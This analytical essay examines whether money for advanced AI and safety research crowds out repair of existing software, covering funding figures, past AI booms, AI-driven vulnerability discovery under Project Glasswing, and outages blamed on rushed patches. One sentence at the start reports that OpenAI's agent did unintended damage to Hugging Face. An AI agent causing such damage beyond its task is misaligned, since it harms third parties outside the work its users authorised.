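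Even these bills partly address present faults. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when a model does unintended damage to someone else, as OpenAI's agent did to Hugging Face in July. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would set rules for frontier models and require companies to disclose mass layoffs due to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

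None of this legislation would do much for the hospital with the faulty booking system, because the system contains no AI. The EU has done more about ordinary software. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, which will require makers of most digital products to fix vulnerabilities, and a directive that lets people claim compensation when defective software injures them. European lawmakers evidently had time that year for both systemic risks from AI and faulty software. This is one example, but it concerns the kind of work that critics expect talk of superintelligence to displace.

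### How much money goes where

Far more money goes to capability work than to long-term safety research. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index that Swoboda and colleagues cite. Total corporate investment in AI, including mergers and acquisitions, was $252.3 billion in 2024, according to a later edition of the index.

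Nobody keeps an official total of spending on long-term AI safety research. Stephen McAleese, who surveyed its funding for the forum LessWrong, estimated that the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a much larger figure, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute in 2024. The press reported this gift in 2024, but Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made it in 2021, and the institute campaigns as well as funding research. It would therefore be wrong to count the gift as one year's spending on research.

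The closest figure to a total for spending on maintaining existing software covers only open-source software, which anyone can use and change for free. The Linux Foundation, GitHub and researchers at Harvard estimated in 2024 that organisations put $7.7 billion a year into it, for new features as well as repairs. About 86% of that was the time of employees and contractors. The research firm Gartner estimated that worldwide spending on information security was $193 billion in 2024.

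| Purpose | Amount | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in generative AI | $25.2 billion | 2023 | AI Index, via Swoboda and colleagues |
| All corporate investment in AI | $252.3 billion | 2024 | AI Index |
| AI safety, largest donor only | about $46 million | 2023 | McAleese |
| One gift to the Future of Life Institute | over $600 million | 2021 | *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, with the date corrected |
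| Open-source software, including staff time | $7.7 billion a year | 2024 | Linux Foundation, GitHub and Harvard |
| Information security | $193 billion | 2024 | Gartner |

The investment figures in these rows are what companies raised or paid for other companies, while Gartner's figure is what customers spent, but they are good enough for comparing sizes. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's $46 million in safety grants was about 0.2% of the combined total for generative AI and those grants. That leaves out government institutes, smaller donors and the safety teams inside AI companies. If these together spent nine times as much as Open Philanthropy, safety research would still have been less than 2% of the total.

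The gap has probably widened since. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft told investors to expect capital spending of roughly $650 billion that year, much of it for AI data centres. Not all of this spending is for far-future AI, because the same data centres run the services people use today to answer questions and write code. Companies would still need many of these data centres even if they expected AI to stop improving.

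Moving the safety money to repairs would make only a modest difference overall. Open Philanthropy's $46 million equals 0.6% of what organisations put into open-source software, or about 4% of the part they give in cash. The money could still do a great deal for the widely used programs that depend on only one or two volunteers. Budget sizes alone don't show whether it would do more good there or in preventing a catastrophe, which depends on the expected value of each.

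### What the funder would have bought instead

When a funder spends money on AI, software repair loses the share that would otherwise have gone to it. The funder's accounts show the total spent on AI. The argument over crowding out is about the share, which depends on the funder.

For Open Philanthropy, d is probably close to zero. Its other big causes have included malaria and the welfare of farm animals, so a dollar it didn't spend on AI safety would more likely have bought bed nets than debugging. An investor who didn't back an AI company would probably have backed another company or bought shares. Some of those companies might have made software more reliable, but most wouldn't have. For a software firm that moves its maintenance engineers to AI, d is much higher.

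Spending on AI capabilities is so large that it matters even if only a small share would otherwise have gone to repairs. If that share was one dollar in 500 of the $25.2 billion for generative AI in 2023, repairs lost about $50 million. That is more than they would have lost if all of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety that year had come from repair budgets. Companies that build AI are therefore the first place to look for crowding out.

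Direct evidence of diversion inside companies is patchy. In May 2025, Microsoft laid off most of a team that had been making the programming language Python faster, during a year in which it was spending tens of billions of dollars on AI data centres. Microsoft didn't say that it had cut the team to pay for AI. That October, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, told its engineers to put off new features while they moved the site to Microsoft's data centres, because GitHub's own had run short of capacity, partly from demand for AI. That demand helped displace work on new features, but the move was meant to keep the site running.

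In December 2025, just after Google released a strong competitor to ChatGPT, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. He told staff to postpone advertising and several new products so that they could improve ChatGPT, including its speed and reliability. Altman's belief in superintelligence evidently didn't stop OpenAI from working on present faults once customers could go elsewhere.

Work on present products can also take resources from work on far-future AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. He said that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing how his own team was treated, so he wasn't a neutral witness.

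AI companies also give some money to maintenance. In March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others gave $12.5 million for open-source security through the Linux Foundation. In April, Anthropic promised another $4 million to open-source organisations, along with up to $100 million in credit for using Mythos to find flaws. The $16.5 million in cash is about 0.2% of annual spending on open-source software. It was partly meant to help maintainers cope with a flood of bug reports from AI tools, a problem the companies' own products had helped cause.

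AI can also crowd out other spending by raising prices. In December 2025, Micron, one of the three big makers of computer memory, said it would stop selling memory to consumers so that it could supply AI data centres, and memory became much more expensive for everybody. A hospital that needs new servers for its booking system may have to spend more on them and less on the engineers who look after the software, whatever its managers believe about AI. This may well be the most common form of crowding out, but it results from the demand for computing power, and safety research uses very little of that.

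Open-source software was also short of money before superintelligence drew much attention or funding. In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, which protected a large part of the world's web traffic. OpenSSL had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations. Only a small circle of people were funding AI safety then, and ChatGPT was eight years away. Companies neglected OpenSSL because it was free and seemed to work.

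### Earlier booms and winters

The record doesn't show reliability work suffering during earlier AI booms and recovering in the "AI winters" that followed, as one would expect if money for ambitious AI came out of the budget for reliable software.

The biggest American AI boom before the present one was the Strategic Computing programme, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started in 1983. The AI Now Institute writes that the programme cost about $1 billion, that fear of Japanese dominance in AI helped to launch it, and that everyone now considers it a failure. DARPA had promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage battles. The vehicle completed a few demonstrations at low speed. From 1987, Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, sharply cut spending on AI.

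It is fair to call the programme a failure if we judge it by what DARPA promised, though not quite everyone does. In 1991, the US armed forces used an AI planning program called DART, which drew on related research, to organise transport for the Gulf War. DARPA officials said that DART had repaid 30 years of spending on AI, but they had an interest in saying so, and the claim is hard to check.

Reliability work grew at the same time as Strategic Computing. In 1983, the Pentagon also started a programme called Software Technology for Adaptable, Reliable Systems, and in 1984 it founded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to improve how its contractors wrote programs. Britain responded to the Japanese challenge with the Alvey programme, which had a budget of about £350 million and included both AI and software engineering among its main subjects. In both countries,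 the fear that encouraged politicians to pay for AI seems to have helped software engineers too.

Strategic Computing also made some people think harder about reliability. In 1984, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility published a critique of the programme, warning that computers could not be trusted with decisions in the confusion of battle.

Three critics from the AI winters wanted money that had gone to AI to be spent on neighbouring research, and none of them proposed using it to repair existing programs. In 1966, a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It recommended funding basic research on language and better ways to help human translators. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had disappointed, especially in robotics, but he still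 saw value in industrial automation and in using computers to study the brain. Schwartz favoured faster computers.

Security did gain funding during the AI winter of the late 1980s, but the Morris worm explains this much better than the cuts to AI do. A graduate student released the worm in November 1988, and it spread from machine to machine, disabling thousands of computers on the early internet. Within weeks, DARPA paid for a centre at the Software Engineering Institute to coordinate responses to such attacks.

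Three AI winters and two government programmes are a small sample, and the 1980s were an easy test of whether AI takes money from software engineering. American military spending was rising fast, so the Pentagon could pay for both without cutting either. A manager with ten engineers and a fixed budget has to take people or money from one to put more into the other.

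## What stronger AI has done to existing software: flaws found, rushed repairs and outages

Some people expect better AI to repair today's software, and events in 2026 came close to testing this. On April 7, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to its Mythos model to find vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had an equally capable model. By late May, the project had about 50 partners, and Anthropic was scanning open-source programs itself. AI has since found flaws much faster than people have repaired them, and some hurried repairs apparently brought down working systems.

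### From finding a flaw to fixing it

A vulnerability goes through five steps before users are safe from it:

1. Somebody finds what looks like a flaw.
2. Somebody else reproduces it, to confirm that it is real, and judges how serious it is.
3. The program's maintainers write a patch.
4. They and their users test the patch with everything that depends on the program.
5. Every user installs it.

Suppose the hospital's booking system runs on PHP, a widely used programming language for websites. PHP's maintainers can fix a flaw in the language, but the hospital still has to check that the booking system works with the new version. The old version may have accepted dates in a sloppy format that the new one rejects. If nobody knows that the booking system relies on the old format, the clerks will discover the problem only when the system stops working after the update.

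Of the steps in fixing software, AI has sped up finding flaws the most. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May. AI also helps to confirm flaws and write patches. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company's scanning product suggests a fix for each flaw, but a person must approve every patch. Testing and installing patches still happen mostly at human speed, because someone has to know what else depends on the program and when it can safely restart.

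If AI finds 100 flaws a week and maintainers can repair ten, the backlog grows by 90 a week, and a better model makes it grow faster. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. They were taking two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

The backlog is dangerous because flaws don't stay secret. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever is sooner. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Google warned in November that criminals were using AI to do this, according to an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

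### Thousands of flaws, hundreds of repairs

The optimists' best example is the web browser Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Shortly afterwards, while testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox.

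Other companies that repair their own code have also moved quickly. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026).

Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, has done much worse. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of its findings in open-source projects, shown here as of November 2.

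| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude identified | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers had received | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, so some of those may be false alarms. Only about one reported flaw in eight had a patch. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, or one in 16 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Between then and November, they patched roughly 100 flaws a month. At that pace, they would need almost four years to deal with the remaining reports, even if no new ones arrived. The true pace may be a little higher, because some maintainers repair flaws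 without announcing it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 repairs, only 15 of them since September. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, took these numbers from a separate public ledger. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger includes a flaw's details only once its disclosure period ends, whereas the main count includes any patch that has landed since the flaw was reported. This probably explains most of the difference. In *Glasswing* (2026), KIberblick also thinks that VulnCheck misread some of the figures, and points out that the figures exclude repairs that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products.

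VulnCheck's other criticisms are better supported. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans, which leave more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic says 94% of reviewed findings are real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix.

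VulnCheck knew of only two cases of attackers using any of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of these flaws may have been minor, or defenders may have fixed them in time. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticized Anthropic for withholding the details and asking people to trust it. The company has a good reason not to publish unpatched flaws, but outsiders can't judge how serious they are until it does.

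AI companies have paid for some of the repairs. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security to its earlier donations. More than 30 projects had joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme by June, according to *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* (2026). The security firm Trail of Bits lent the programme 25 engineers, about a fifth of its workforce, for five days. The engineers may have been more useful than the credits, because credits buy more use of AI, but maintainers are shortest of people who can check and repair code. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

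### Proving that code is correct

Repairing flaws one at a time doesn't stop programmers from making the same mistakes again. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* suggests having AI rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, as Sumner did when he moved Bun to Rust.

Machine-checked proof can rule out many more kinds of mistake. Programmers first write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. They then write a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and a small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. Testing can't guarantee that the code will work on inputs that weren't tested.

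The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification. Ordinary testing and use had revealed 16 defects, and work on the proof revealed another 144. DARPA later funded a project that put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. The project gave hackers control of one part of the onboard computer, but they couldn't reach the rest.

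The proof took about 11 person-years, not counting the general tools the researchers built. At the same rate per line, proving Bun's 535,496 lines correct would take almost 680 person-years, which is why so few programs have such proofs. With AI, they could take far less human work. A model can try thousands of proof steps, and nobody has to trust the model because the checker rejects every wrong step.

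People would still have to get the specification right. Suppose the hospital proves that its booking system gives every patient a valid appointment time. If nobody specified that two patients can't have the same appointment, the system could still double-book them, even though the proof is correct. The proof for seL4 also assumes that the hardware works properly.

### The outages of November 11–17

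Many people suspected AI after several outages in one week of November. The American government and most of the organisations affected said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Officials tied some of the outages to rushed patches, but the two that disrupted the most people seem to have had other causes.

Microsoft's email service failed for almost 24 hours, starting on November 11 according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues and on November 12 according to Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*. Woodruff (2026) summarises the company's report in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*. In July, Microsoft had installed a fix on the gateway servers that handle traffic to its services. The fix contained a bug that froze a server under a certain kind of load, which did not occur for more than three months. Then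 Microsoft's chat program, Teams, switched to a gateway it shared with email while about 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service. When American offices reached their busiest hours, servers began to freeze. The system moved users from the frozen servers to the remaining ones, which overloaded those too, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with it. The company hasn't said what the July fix was for, so it may have been related to a flaw that AI found. But the patch ran for three months, which makes it a poor example of the rush in November. Engineers couldn't simply undo the change because it was so old.

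On November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Deutscher traces this to the failure of a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, which disrupted radar data and communication with aircraft, and says more than 12,000 flights were cancelled. According to Woodruff, the FAA said that a flood of connection attempts had made its old equipment unstable, but it was still looking for the root cause.

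Several smaller failures followed. On November 16, some of the applications that United Airlines pilots use went down for half an hour, which affected fewer than 150 flights. The next day, Apple blamed an internal update for trouble with its App Store and music service, and the hotel company Marriott had a technical problem with sign-ins. None of these companies said its problem came from patching a flaw that AI had found.

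The clearest case of an outage due to patching was at the National Security Agency (NSA). On November 17, it lost a network that its staff use for classified messages. The agency said this happened during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that after organisations patched the serious PHP flaws that AI had helped to find in October, some systems did "not come back up" as expected. He said this was what had happened at the NSA.

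The evidence about the banks is weaker. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all had outages that week. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's office told Fortune that botched patches had caused both the "banking outages" and the NSA's, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. The Washington Sun, citing three anonymous sources, similarly reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told Congress this. JPMorgan, however, blamed a software bug. Jonathan Gould, the official who oversees national banks, called its outage an "isolated incident" but planned a thorough investigation, according to Kitson (2026), in *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs*.

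Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026), from a small fact-checking site, rates the Washington Sun's story misleading because the official explanations differ from it. That rating seems too harsh for the NSA part of the story, since installing patches is routine maintenance and Clayton spoke on the record. Caution makes more sense for the part about the banks, because a bad patch can introduce a software bug, but JPMorgan hasn't said that one did.

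### Why people rush

Organisations have far more patches to install than before. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, a record, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update, because there are so many and attackers can quickly exploit a known flaw.

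Installing a patch without testing it can be the right decision each time and still make an outage likely over many patches. Suppose an unpatched flaw gives attackers a 1% chance each week of a break-in that would cost a hospital $1 million. Waiting a week to test the patch then costs $10,000 on average. Installing it untested carries a 2% chance of an outage that costs $200,000, or $4,000 on average. A week of testing would cut that chance to 0.5%, which saves only $3,000 on average, so the hospital should install the patch immediately. But if it installs 100 such patches untested, and their risks are independent, it has an 87% chance of at least one outage.

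The answer changes if the chance of a break-in is only 0.1% each week. Waiting then costs $1,000, so the hospital should test the patch first. Most flaws are probably more like this one. Kitson reports that researchers had documented 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, and that attackers had exploited just over 1,300. An organisation that rushes every patch is therefore taking many unnecessary risks. But nobody knows in advance exactly which flaws attackers will exploit, and the share they exploit may rise as AI makes attacks cheaper.

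Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos had exposed, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites. If all 4,000 worked on this full time at $150,000 a year each, the bank would spend $600 million a year. In this case, advanced AI led the bank to put more work into its existing software. The repairs may also have taken staff away from other maintenance, depending on what the 3,000 employees would otherwise have been doing.

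### Flaws older than the boom

Many of these flaws are much older than the AI boom. When Anthropic announced Mythos, its examples included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The OpenBSD flaw is older than Lanier's essay. The AI boom can't have caused these mistakes, and since nobody knew about them, nobody was leaving them for a future AI to repair.

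Two examples aren't enough to establish how old a typical flaw is, and Anthropic had reason to choose impressive ones. Some flaws are new, such as the bug in Microsoft's July fix, and AI-written code adds others. More spending on security in recent years might also have uncovered the old flaws sooner. But OpenBSD's developers are famous for auditing their code, so neglect isn't a good explanation for every old flaw, and some were too hard for people to find.

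Once maintainers have received a report of a flaw, leaving it unfixed is a choice. Maintainers told Anthropic that they had too little time, whereas Lanier's explanation would be that they expect better AI to deal with the flaw.

### A temporary peak, or a bill for years of neglect

Steinhauer expects a "bell curve", in which discoveries and patches rise and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems. He compares this to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse. Anthropic likewise describes a risky interim period, after which developers will use AI to catch bugs before release.

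Steinhauer's forecast makes sense if the number of flaws is limited. Suppose a browser contains 1,000 flaws that today's models can find, and its makers fix a fifth of those remaining each month. After a year, fewer than 70 are left. But a better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, as Mythos did in Firefox, and programmers keep adding new code. Every major model may therefore bring a new peak, so the forecast depends on each peak being lower than the last.

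Others blame the outages on decades of neglected maintenance. In *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, Tangermann (2026) reports that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said organisations were putting new technology "on top of really old computer systems". Organisations that have kept their equipment current and written good tests can probably handle many patches at once, but those that have put this work off for years must now catch up while attackers are getting better tools.

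If the surge is temporary, Microsoft's monthly count of fixes should fall clearly during 2027, outages linked to patches should fall with it, and Mozilla should find far fewer than 271 flaws when it scans Firefox with the next major model. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws fixed by Microsoft in November, fewer than in October but nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. One month's fall, measured by a different source, is not enough to show that the surge is ending.

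If neglect is the main problem, outages should continue in 2027 even after the number of patches falls, mostly at organisations with old equipment and few tests. The backlog of open-source repairs should also keep growing, because volunteers will be at least as busy as they are now. Both forecasts could come true for different organisations. Mozilla will probably end up with a sounder browser, while the hospital with a program nobody understands will struggle to install even a good patch safely.

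The pressure on maintainers will soon increase. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027. At two weeks per patch, a volunteer working alone could fix six serious flaws within 90 days, but only two within 30.
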